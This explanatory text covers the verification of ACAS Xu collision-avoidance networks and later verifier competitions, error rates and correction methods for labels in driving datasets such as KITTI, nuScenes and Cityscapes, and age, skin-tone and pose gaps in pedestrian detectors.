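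Property *φ*₈ concerns an intruder behind the drone that is flying in nearly the same direction, with 100 seconds left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. If the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should either continue it or report that the conflict is over:

if 0 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ *θ* ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ *ψ* ≤ 0.1 and both speeds lie between 600 and 1,200,
then "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

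After 11.1 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network gave another output. The table gave a different answer for that input, so the compression had introduced the error. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *φ*₁: distant, much slower intruder, so the "clear" score stays below a limit | 45 | held for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
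| *φ*₂: same situation, so "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| *φ*₃: intruder ahead and approaching, so never "clear" | 42 | held for all | 7.8 hours |
| *φ*₄: slower intruder ahead and flying away, so never "clear" | 42 | held for all | 3.5 hours |
| *φ*₅, *φ*₆, *φ*₉, *φ*₁₀: a specific advisory in a specific region | 1 each | all held | 89 hours in total |
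| *φ*₇: large vertical separation, so never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | |
| *φ*₈: continue "weak left" or report "clear" | 1 | failed | 11.1 hours |

### Safe single steps and unsafe flights

Each of these properties concerns one run of a network. Property *φ*₃ ensures that a drone turns when an intruder is straight ahead, but the turn could come too late or go the wrong way, and the network could reverse it a second later. To check whether the aircraft avoid each other, a verifier has to include their motion, as in a closed-loop test.

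In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) did this for the 45 networks under conditions that favoured the system. The intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the drone followed every advisory immediately and exactly.

Their method starts from the near collisions and works backwards:

1. Round positions, speeds and headings before they enter the network, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The network then has only a finite number of possible inputs, so the verifier can simply run it on each one.
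2. Divide all possible near collisions into groups, 1,267,200 of them at this rounding.
3. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and keep only the positions in which the network would really have given the advisory that led to the group.
4. Repeat this until no earlier positions remain, which proves the group unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. In that case, a complete encounter ends in a near collision.
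5. Replay any such encounter without the rounding. If the aircraft then miss each other, use finer steps and try again.

The search usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and the replay without rounding confirmed it. In one encounter, a fast intruder approached a slow drone. The network ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the drone was too slow to avoid it. A larger range might solve this, and the original table would probably have had the same problem with the same range. Another encounter, in which the intruder was catching up from behind, is harder to excuse. The drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back. As with the "do not climb" advice, the near collision would not have happened without the system.

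A third encounter revealed a possible cause, the way programmers had represented an angle. An intruder almost directly behind the drone has an angle *θ* close to π on one side and close to −π on the other. When the intruder crossed between them, the input jumped by about 6.28 although the intruder had hardly moved, and the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision. Bak and Tran call the jump a strong candidate for the root cause. Giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle instead would remove the jump.

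Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million, the number that developers had used to evaluate the system. When the aircraft stayed at the same height, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average, or one in about 88,000 encounters. When they were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. The random encounters covered all permitted speeds evenly, unlike real traffic, so these rates do not measure the risk in service. But when failures are this rare in random encounters, a large simulation study can miss one that a backward search finds quickly.

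The method also proved that the system with rounding is safe, under the stated assumptions, if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It does not automatically apply to the original networks, which do not round their inputs. Developers could put the same rounding into the aircraft if they accepted slightly worse steering. The proof failed at speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and Bak and Tran found a near collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

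### Verifiers in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property in the ACAS Xu set, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The tools found that the property held in 139 combinations and failed in 47. The set includes *φ*₇, for which Reluplex had found no answer.

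The best tools calculate bounds on the output using the interval arithmetic described in the Patriot section. When the bounds are too loose, they split the problem to remove false alarms. In the network with two units, each unit's output lies between 0 and 6, so adding the bounds puts *y* between 0 and 12 and cannot rule out a score below 1. If the verifier splits the inputs at *x* = 5, one unit always contributes at least 1 in each half, so the verifier needs to check only two cases instead of four.

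Larger networks remain difficult to verify. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. On two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool solved 160 of 200 problems, and on a set that the organisers had chosen partly for its difficulty, it solved 38 of 60. The property tested in these problems, local robustness, is also less demanding than *φ*₃. It requires only that the classification of one particular picture stay the same if every pixel changes slightly. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which are often used for images, but a proof about one picture and its near copies gives little assurance about other street scenes.

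Rounding errors can make these results unreliable, as they did the Patriot's clock. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded a millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct proof. The onboard computer also rounds when it runs the network. Even if a proof correctly shows that the network's exact score never falls below 2, the computer might return 1.9999999.

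Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it with an input that only nearly violated it, and both could count as right. Since 2026, a counterexample has to violate the property exactly in a fixed reference program before it can count against another tool's proof. Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, did so once.

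AI has begun to reduce the effort these proofs take. Jeannin and colleagues wrote the proof steps for KeYmaera X by hand, and most of their effort went into simplifying arithmetic with 18 variables. AI systems can now write long formal proofs. A proof checker examines every step in the same way whoever wrote it, so an AI's mistakes cannot make an invalid proof pass unless the checker is faulty. It is still unclear how much effort this saves on flight software.

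The competition offers a more concrete example, though of a verifier and not a proof. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who had also worked on the closed-loop analysis, built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It came second, solving 3,108 problems to the winner's 3,164, with no recorded wrong answers. However, the competition does not yet require tools to back the answer "holds" with a proof that another program can check. Unless the right answer is known in advance, a false "holds" is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers want to require such proofs eventually, which would matter even more for verifiers that no person has written line by line.

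### The choice of property and model

Even when proofs take less computation, people must still decide what to prove. Property *φ*₂ required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex correctly found that 35 of 36 networks violated this property, but the researchers later concluded that the violations were acceptable. The networks strongly prefer to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" badly even when the intruder is far away. The mistake was in the requirement, as it was for Mars Polar Lander, and only someone who knew how the system should behave could recognise it.

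The model of the encounter matters just as much. When Jeannin and colleagues varied the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration but kept the table the same, the number of situations that failed the looser condition changed by a factor of 28. They had also written their own model of the aircraft's motion instead of reusing the one from which the table was computed. This was sensible, because any mistakes in that model would have carried over into the proof.

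Even so, in both their model and Bak and Tran's, the intruder flies in a straight line when seen from above. The proof for drones flying faster than 1,000 feet per second therefore does not cover an intruder that turns towards the drone.

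## Wrong and missing labels in driving datasets

The ACAS Xu networks learned from a table of scores that a computer had calculated, and engineers could compare the networks with that table. A network that detects pedestrians in street scenes learns from labels that people made, and there is no table to check those labels against. Developers usually also test the network on labels from the same source, so labeling mistakes can cause errors in the network and also keep testers from noticing them.

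### How a driving dataset gets its labels

Labelling begins with written instructions. Kognic, which makes labelling software, says in its guide *Annotation Instructions* that these list the classes to mark and explain how to mark them, for example by leaving the side mirrors out of a box round a car. Annotators then draw the boxes, often starting from "pre-labels" placed by software. In the tool described in Kognic's *2D/3D boxes in sequence*, clicking on a pre-label creates an identical object. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, tells workers to adjust any boxes already in their lidar frames and add others as needed.

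Companies seldom publish how they check their labels. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account for nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Annotators marked objects in two frames per second, and software filled in some boxes by interpolation. Each object got a three-dimensional box, one of 23 classes, and attributes such as its pose. An outside company, Scale AI, did this work and ran several rounds of quality checks but did not document them.

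The nuScenes team then checked every object's track, the series of boxes that marks it over time. Reviewers easily lose their overview of a scene in an interactive editor, so the team also rendered each scene as a video and found several missing labels that way. Finally, it listed objects of unusual size or position and corrected the wrong labels by hand.

### Missing objects, loose boxes and wrong classes

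Measuring how many errors survive such checks requires labeling the images again. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabeled images from two driving datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC. Annotators placed a point on every possible object, in three rounds. Others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people then judged the class of each object. The table compares the original driving labels with the new ones. "Clear" objects are at least 40 pixels high and have a class probability of at least 80%, based on the annotators' answers. Percentages are relative to the number of original labels.

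| | Missing | Loose box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all objects | 22,710 (57.4%) | 7,167 (18.1%) | 1,026 (2.6%) |
| KITTI, clear objects | 961 (2.4%) | 2,174 (5.5%) | 479 (1.2%) |
| Cityscapes, all objects | 5,249 (8.4%) | 2,385 (3.8%) | 85 (0.1%) |
| Cityscapes, clear objects | 2,229 (3.6%) | 1,318 (2.1%) | 56 (0.1%) |

The 57.4% figure for KITTI is misleading on its own because the new count includes objects that KITTI's makers deliberately left unlabelled, in regions they had marked "don't care". Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing labels are the main error in all four datasets, but among clear objects this is true only for Cityscapes. Loose boxes are more common in the other three.

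Objects that look small in an image still matter for driving. With an assumed focal length of 700 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall falls below the 40-pixel cut-off when more than about 30 metres away. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in just over two seconds.

Some disagreements about class come from the definition, such as whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, an earlier study of KITTI's pedestrians, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) split the question "Is it a pedestrian?" into two simpler ones, whether the object is a real human and what the person is doing. For the second question, walking, running and standing formed one answer, and riding or driving formed another. Someone pushing a bicycle is walking, so the correct answers classify that person as a pedestrian.

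At least 11 people answered each question, and the researchers multiplied the share who saw a human by the share who chose "walking". If all 11 see a human, but only 7 choose "walking" and 4 choose "riding", the probability of a pedestrian is 1 × 7/11, or 64%. This counts as a pedestrian with a cut-off of 50% but not with one of 80%. In 1,497 images with 896 original pedestrian labels, the number of overlooked pedestrians ranged from 42 to 683, depending on the cut-off, the minimum size and how "don't care" regions were treated. The study's headline figure, that at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, also depends on these choices. The same strict calculation gives 13% for pedestrians at least 40 pixels high.

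### Why a consistent mistake does more harm

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 pedestrians, 500 of whom are pushing bicycles. In one version, tired annotators label a random 5% of all pedestrians as cyclists. In the other, annotators follow a mistaken instruction to label anyone with a bicycle as a cyclist. Both versions contain 500 wrong labels. Suppose the model can tell whether a person is pushing a bicycle, and learns the most common label for each group.

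| | Random mistakes | Wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 500 | 500 |
| People pushing bicycles who are labelled "cyclist" | about 25 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| The model's answer for them | pedestrian | cyclist |
| Score on test labels with the same kind of error | 95% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 95% |

Random labelling mistakes mostly cancel out in training, though they still reduce accuracy somewhat. Consistent mistakes, such as those caused by a wrong labelling instruction, become a training bias. If the test labels contain the same mistakes, the biased model scores higher than an accurate one, because repeating the mistakes counts as correct. More data reduces the effect of random errors, but more data labelled under the same wrong instruction reinforces the bias. A dataset can also be biased when every label is correct, if its images show too few people from some groups.

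Missing labels tend to be systematic because annotators most often overlook small, hidden and crowded objects. During training, an unlabelled pedestrian counts as background, so training penalises the detector for finding that person. In a test, the same correct detection counts as a false alarm.

In 2026, Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors against the old and the new labels, using average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. On KITTI, three detectors fine-tuned on the original labels scored much lower against the new ones, with RT-DETR falling from 78.5 to 27.3. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because detections that had counted as false alarms now matched labels. It moved from fourth place to first on KITTI and from fourth to second on Cityscapes, where all six scores rose. Penquitt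 and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable, which fits their results on everyday photographs better than those on driving data.

RT-DETR may still be useful on the road despite its collapse on KITTI, because it was trained on KITTI's old labeling conventions, including which regions to ignore, and the new labels follow different ones. The comparison also changed only the test labels, so it does not measure how much a detector would improve if it were trained on corrected labels.

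### Confident learning on twelve images

Labelling everything again is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to find the labels most likely to be wrong. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely used method for class labels, which compares each label with the predictions of a model that was not trained on that example. To get such predictions, engineers can divide the data into four parts, train a model on three, predict the labels of the fourth, and repeat this until they have predictions for every part.

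The following invented example has three classes. The middle columns give the model's probabilities, and the last two are results of the steps below.

| Image | Label | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Motorcyclist | Probable class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | pedestrian | 0.8 |
| 2 | pedestrian | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | pedestrian | 0.7 |
| 3 | pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | pedestrian | 0.8 |
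| 4 | pedestrian | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | cyclist | −0.6 |
| 5 | pedestrian | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | none | 0.2 |
| 6 | cyclist | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | cyclist | 0.8 |
| 7 | cyclist | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | cyclist | 0.7 |
| 8 | cyclist | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | pedestrian | −0.6 |
| 9 | cyclist | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | motorcyclist | 0.1 |
| 10 | motorcyclist | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | motorcyclist | 0.2 |
| 11 | motorcyclist | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | motorcyclist | −0.1 |
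| 12 | motorcyclist | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | cyclist | −0.7 |

The threshold for a class is the average probability that the model gives to that class across the images labelled with it. For pedestrians it is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.5)/5 = 0.66. For cyclists it is 0.60, and for motorcyclists 0.37. The model generally gives low probabilities to images labelled as motorcyclists, so 0.4 is fairly high for that class.

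**Count matrix.** An image's probable class is the one whose probability reaches its threshold. If several do, the highest probability wins, and if none does, as with image 5, the method leaves the image out. Counting the images by label and probable class gives this matrix:

| Label | Probably pedestrian | Probably cyclist | Probably motorcyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 1 | 2 | 1 |
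| Motorcyclist | 0 | 1 | 2 |

**Joint distribution.** The next step scales each row to the number of images with that label, then divides by the total number of images. Only four of the five "pedestrian" images are in the matrix, so the first row becomes 3.75, 1.25 and 0. The other rows are already complete. Dividing by 12 gives the estimated share of the dataset in each cell. Cyclists labelled as pedestrians, for example, make up 1.25/12, or about 10%. The cells off the diagonal add up to 4.25/12, so the method estimates that about 35% of the labels, or roughly four, are wrong.

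The margin is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. Reviewers start with images 12, 4 and 8, which have the lowest margins.

The fourth image they choose depends on the version of the method they use. One version selects the images counted off the diagonal, which adds image 9. Another selects the four images with the lowest margins in the whole dataset, which adds image 11. The model gave these two images identical probabilities, and only their labels differ. Both versions rank plain mistakes first, but the choice of borderline images depends on details of the calculation.

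Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang proved that the method finds every error exactly under certain conditions, one of which is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Driving data break this condition, because a pedestrian with a bicycle is much more likely to be labeled "cyclist" than one without. If the labeling instructions caused the mistake, a model trained on the other images would probably also predict "cyclist" with high confidence, and the wrong label would end up at the bottom of the review list.

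### Ten test sets in 2021

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten well-known collections of images, text and audio, none of them about driving. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, or a sample of the flagged examples in the two largest collections. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images.

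Correcting these errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the whole test set, but almost reversed it on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from 1st to 29th place, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks had learned the annotators' habitual mistakes. This is plausible, but the choice of images may explain part of the reversal. The subset contained only images for which people had agreed with the alternative label suggested by confident learning. For ImageNet, those suggestions came from ResNet-50, which rose to second place.

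The method also missed many faulty labels. When experts checked a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which would bring the total share of problem labels close to 20%. Some correct but unusual examples looked like errors, such as a photograph of the view from a cockpit labelled as an aeroplane. A driving team that deleted every flagged example without checking it could lose the rare vehicles and odd poses most important for training its detector. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* likewise reports that, in 2021 experiments on the CIFAR-10 image set, the errors people recognised did not match those that confident learning found.

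### Finding boxes that nobody drew

This form of confident learning checks only existing labels, so it cannot find a pedestrian that was never labeled. The usual alternative is to run a detector and review the detections that match no label. Most of these are the detector's mistakes. In the 2026 tests, only 1.8% of Grounding DINO's unmatched detections on KITTI and 1.5% on Cityscapes pointed to a real label error.

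Reviewing the most confident detections first works much better. At the best cut-off, 57% of the selected detections on KITTI were real label errors, and these made up 62% of all the errors. On Cityscapes the figures were 28% and 44%. This simple ranking beat three specialised methods, although one had to use a different detector, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Earlier studies had tested such methods largely on artificial errors, which seem to be easier to find. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) describes a network trained entirely on deliberately damaged labels. The network found real errors in Cityscapes, but according to the paper, simulated errors probably do not cover every kind.

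Ranking a detector's proposals cannot recover an object that the detector failed to propose. In the 2025 study of KITTI pedestrians, one detector could find at most 186 of 330 missing or badly placed labels, and another at most 260. When Penquitt and colleagues included people who appeared very small in the images, up to 66% of the errors went unnoticed. A detector may also miss a person whom annotators overlooked because of poor light or a parked van.

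### Checks across frames and sensors

Video allows checks that need no model. In a dataset labelled twice per second, a car that moves 40 metres between two labelled frames would be travelling at 288 km/h, so the annotator has probably given two different cars the same identity. If a car has boxes at 0, 0.5 and 1.5 seconds and nothing hid it in between, the box at 1.0 seconds is missing. A parked car whose box doubles in length from one frame to the next also suggests a labelling error.

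A second sensor provides another check. The nuScenes team projected lidar points onto the camera images to see whether the outlines of objects lined up, which tests the sensors' timing and calibration before errors are attributed to annotators. The team also discarded boxes that contained no lidar or radar points. Such rules can introduce bias. Annotators marked some objects that lidar or radar had detected but no camera could see, and Fong and colleagues acknowledge that this unfairly penalises detectors that use only cameras.

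Checking labels for consistency across frames cannot reveal an object that annotators missed in every frame. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) therefore combines consistency checks with a lidar detector. Its tool, Fixy, links the detector's boxes over time and excludes every track that already has a human label. It then scores how plausible the remaining tracks are, using the sizes and speeds of objects in existing labels but not the detector's own confidence.

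In the paper's example, the detector sees an unlabelled truck in two frames. Its box volumes, 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres, have likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39, and its speed of 2 metres per second has a likelihood of 0.21. The score is the average logarithm:

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21)/3 = −1.17

A false detection might instead grow and jump between frames. With made-up likelihoods of 0.37, 0.02 and 0.01, it would score −3.17, so the truck would come first on the reviewer's list.

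Kang and colleagues tried this on the ride-hailing company Lyft's public dataset, which a commercial vendor had labelled. They found unlabelled objects in 32 of 46 scenes, including a truck within 25 metres of the car. On average, 69% of Fixy's ten highest-ranked suggestions were real errors, compared with 39% for the better of two versions of a hand-written consistency check. That average covers only scenes known to contain errors, so a reviewer checking the whole dataset would see more false alarms. In one carefully audited scene from the researchers' own data, Fixy found 18 of 24 missing tracks. It also found a motorcycle close to the car that both the vendor and an earlier internal audit had missed because other vehicles hid it for all but a fraction of a second.

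A detector trained on Kang and colleagues' own audited data performed better than one trained on Lyft's data. They attribute the difference mainly to cleaner labels and may be right, but the datasets also differed in sensors, classes and sampling rate.

### The cost of finding an error

None of these studies gives a single figure for the work needed to find an error, but their data allow rough estimates. In the ImageNet review, a crowd worker spent about 5 seconds on an image. Five workers checked each image, and 42% of the flagged images had errors, so each error took about one minute of work to find. Experts spent 67 seconds per image, and at least two looked at each one, so they needed more than 5 minutes per error among the flagged images and about 14 minutes among the unflagged ones.

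Boxes in street scenes take longer to check. For KITTI's pedestrians, the two-question check with extra answers for doubtful cases took 78 seconds of human work per box. If 57% of the suggestions are real errors, as in the confidence ranking, finding each error takes a little over 2 minutes. Checking every unmatched detection, with 1.8% real errors, would take more than an hour per error. Both estimates combine results from different studies, one of which covers other classes besides pedestrians, so only the large difference between the estimates is reliable.

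Faster checking can make a dataset worse. Asking 11 people the single question "Is it a pedestrian?" took only 38 seconds per box but introduced several hundred new errors, and Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality reviews added more errors than they removed. Chance explains part of this. If 60% of all annotators would call a figure a pedestrian, a panel of 11 will still vote against that label about one time in four, and a panel of 33 about one time in eight.

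### Labels made by other models

Developers can avoid much of this cost by having a large model write the labels. Waymo, the robotaxi company, lists a dataset of about 3 million questions and answers on driving scenes, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built from its data. Software generated the text, and according to the listing, a human-verified version may follow. If the labelling model consistently misses people behind parked cars, a detector trained on its labels will tend to miss them too. Checking the labels with the same model would not help, because it would miss the same people.

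Human reviewers miss some errors in labels proposed by software because they tend to accept the suggestions. Penquitt and colleagues tested this effect in 2026 by asking people to identify an object's class with and without a proposed answer. Seeing a proposal raised the probability that people chose that class by about 6 percentage points in Cityscapes and 17 points for kitchen objects in COCO, but not at all in KITTI. The effect seems to depend on how hard the objects are to recognise. When the software has not labelled an object, the reviewer has no suggestion to reject and must notice that the label is missing.

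Another safeguard is to compare automatic labels with a smaller set that people have verified. Waymo describes this check for a collection of body keypoints, which mark the positions of pedestrians' joints. The comparison gives a good estimate of the overall error rate but can easily miss a rare, consistent mistake. If the labelling model gets wrong a kind of pedestrian that makes up one label in a thousand, a random sample of 500 verified labels has a 61% chance of containing no pedestrians of that kind.

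## Pedestrian detectors that miss some groups of people more often

A detector trained on correctly labeled images can still be biased if few of them show children, because it has few examples from which to learn what children look like. Developers can easily overlook this bias if they judge the detector by a single score for all pedestrians.

### Why some groups are harder to detect

Street photographs underrepresent some groups of people. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, labelled 589 pedestrians in test photographs from the French research institute INRIA. Only 7% were children, although about 18% of people in France are under 15. Brandão suggests that many children are in school when people take such pictures.

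According to *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), a shortage of examples of a group harms detection of that group because the examples cover less of its variety and count for less in training. The training program adjusts the detector to reduce the total error over all examples, so a group with 3.5 times as many examples can have up to 3.5 times as much influence on the result.

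Other causes would remain even if the training images showed equal numbers of people from each group. In an image from the camera assumed earlier, with its focal length of 700 pixels, a 1.1-metre child at 20 metres is as small as a 1.7-metre adult at 31 metres. Children also run, sit and bend down more often than adults, so their outlines vary more. In poor light, anyone whose clothes or skin are close in brightness to the background is harder to detect.

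### An average that hides the children

The miss rate is the share of people in the images that a detector fails to find:

miss rate = people missed / (people found + people missed)

The gap between two groups is the difference between their miss rates, in percentage points. A person usually counts as found if the area shared by the detector's box and the labelled box is at least half of the total area the two boxes together cover.

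Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, measured such gaps for eight detectors and later revised their results. The revised miss rates for one of the best detectors, Cascade R-CNN, correspond to these numbers:

| | People | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 1,000 | 5.1% |
| Children | 591 | 157 | 26.6% |
| Everyone | 20,115 | 1,157 | 5.8% |

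The overall miss rate is close to the miss rate for adults because 97% of the people are adults. If the detector had missed every child, it would still have found 92% of all pedestrians.

### Wilson and colleagues on skin tone

Wilson and colleagues used BDD100K, a collection of American street scenes. Annotators sorted pedestrians into lighter-skinned (types 1 to 3) and darker-skinned (types 4 to 6) groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to predict how easily skin burns. The annotators disagreed so often about small figures that the researchers kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people for the test.

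The researchers then scored eight versions of two detectors by average precision. The gap depended heavily on how exactly a box had to fit:

| Overlap required | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 |

A box 50 pixels wide that lies 10 pixels too far to the left shares 40 of the 60 pixels that it and the correct box span together. That is an overlap of 67%, so it passes the first test and fails the second. The detectors therefore seem to have found both groups about equally well but drawn less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. A badly placed box could still give a planner the wrong position for someone, but missing a pedestrian is a much more serious fault.

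Labelling conventions may also explain part of the gap. These detectors had been trained on COCO, whose boxes generally leave out umbrellas and suitcases, while BDD100K's boxes often include them. When Wilson and colleagues trained one of the networks on BDD100K instead, its gap under the stricter test shrank from 9.5 to 6.3 points.

### What survived the revision of Li and colleagues' study

Li and colleagues combined BDD100K with three sets of European street images, one of them taken at night. They had labels in 8,311 images for the age group of 20,115 people, the sex of 16,070 and the skin tone of 3,513. Two annotators labelled age and sex independently, and a third person helped settle disagreements. The skin-tone labels came from Wilson and colleagues.

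The journal ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology published the final version in 2025 as *Bias behind the Wheel*. The new title no longer mentions skin tone, for good reason:

| Average gap over eight detectors | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Age | children missed more, by 19.67 points | children missed more, by 20.14 points |
| Skin tone | dark-skinned people missed more, by 7.52 points | light-skinned people missed more, by 0.44 points |
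| Sex | 1.1 points | female pedestrians missed more, by 1.19 points (not significant) |

Both versions list the same numbers of images and labels, so extra data cannot explain the change. Only the age gap is a strong result. All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. For skin tone, the difference was significant in three detectors, all of which missed light-skinned people more often.

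King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* reported the original 7.5% gap and attributed it largely to the shortage of dark-skinned people in training images. The shortage is real, but the gap no longer appears in the final results. These results fit Wilson and colleagues' findings quite well, because Li and colleagues required only a 50% overlap. But the two studies use the same skin-tone labels, so they are not independent evidence.

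In the revised results, darkness made detection worse for everyone, but not equally. The gap in miss rates between female and male pedestrians rose from 0.09 percentage points by day to 3.37 at night, and the gap between children and adults rose from 22.45 to 25.48. At night, the miss rate for light-skinned people was 3.16 points higher than for dark-skinned people.

The eight detectors in the average also differ widely. Cascade R-CNN missed children about five times as often as adults. PRNet, designed specifically for pedestrians, missed 45% of adults and 61% of children, a ratio of only 1.4. A manufacturer would be unlikely to choose PRNet for its smaller ratio, because it missed so many people in both groups.

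All these rates are for single photographs, but a detector in a car has many chances to detect a pedestrian as the car approaches. If misses were independent, a detector that misses 26.6% of children would miss the same child five times in a row only 0.13% of the time. The true figure is probably much higher, because a child who is small and half in shadow in one frame usually still is in the next.

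### Newer detectors and people without labels

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. They compared poses instead of ages. On average, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with straight legs close together, as people often stand when waiting at a kerb, than for people in a walking pose. It was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side, as they are when crossing in front of the car, than for people seen from behind.

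These figures depend on the minimum confidence at which a detection counts. The small general version of YOLOv12 missed 6% of people with no minimum and 62% with a minimum of 75%. Miss rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same minimum.

Recent results for skin tone and sex are less worrying. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that another recent detector, YOLO11, found about 82% to 83% of people in each demographic group. The small differences between groups ran in opposite directions in two datasets. Neither dataset consists of driving scenes, so this is only indirect evidence about cars.

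It is harder to measure how often detectors miss wheelchair users, because most driving datasets do not identify them. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) reports that datasets such as KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo's do not distinguish pedestrians with mobility aids from others, so nobody can calculate a separate miss rate for these pedestrians from the labels. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that an older collection of 17,000 images makes the distinction but covers only indoor scenes.

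Liu and colleagues recorded about 28,000 outdoor images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes. The best of seven detectors reached an average precision of 49.5, but the score also falls when a detector confuses any of nine similar categories. For example, a car could still brake if its detector confused a person in a wheelchair with a person pushing an empty one. The team filmed graduate students acting in a Montreal car park, in one day and from a four-metre pole, so the images don't match a car's view or represent the full range of wheelchair users.

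Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, collected 467 test images of different types of wheelchair. Their classifiers did well on clear images and worse on strongly blurred ones. They aimed to help vehicles accommodate wheelchair users as passengers, not to detect them in the road.

The age, skin-tone and pose results also rely on street images from Europe and the United States, so they provide little evidence about places where people dress differently, carry loads on their heads or share the road with more animals and carts.

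### Is it the group, or size, distance and light?

Whether researchers should correct for size depends on their question. They should leave the size difference in if they want to know whether a child 20 metres away is in more danger than an adult at the same distance, because the child really is smaller. If they want to know why, they should compare children and adults who are equally tall in the image. If detectors still missed children more often, that would suggest the cause was posture, clothing or a lack of training examples.

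Li and colleagues found that both children and undetected people tend to have small bounding boxes. Size is therefore a plausible cause of the gap, but they did not compare children and adults with boxes of equal size. Their test also left out anyone less than 50 pixels high. With the camera's 700-pixel focal length, an adult could be included up to 24 metres away, but a 1.1-metre child only up to 15 metres. If the children in the test were closer than the adults on average, the gap at equal distance could be larger than 20 points.

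They also removed up to 80% of the adults from the test and found that the age gap persisted. This result was almost certain, because the number of adults in a test doesn't affect the share of children a detector misses. To find out whether having too few children in the training data causes the gap, researchers would have to train the same detector on sets with different proportions of children.

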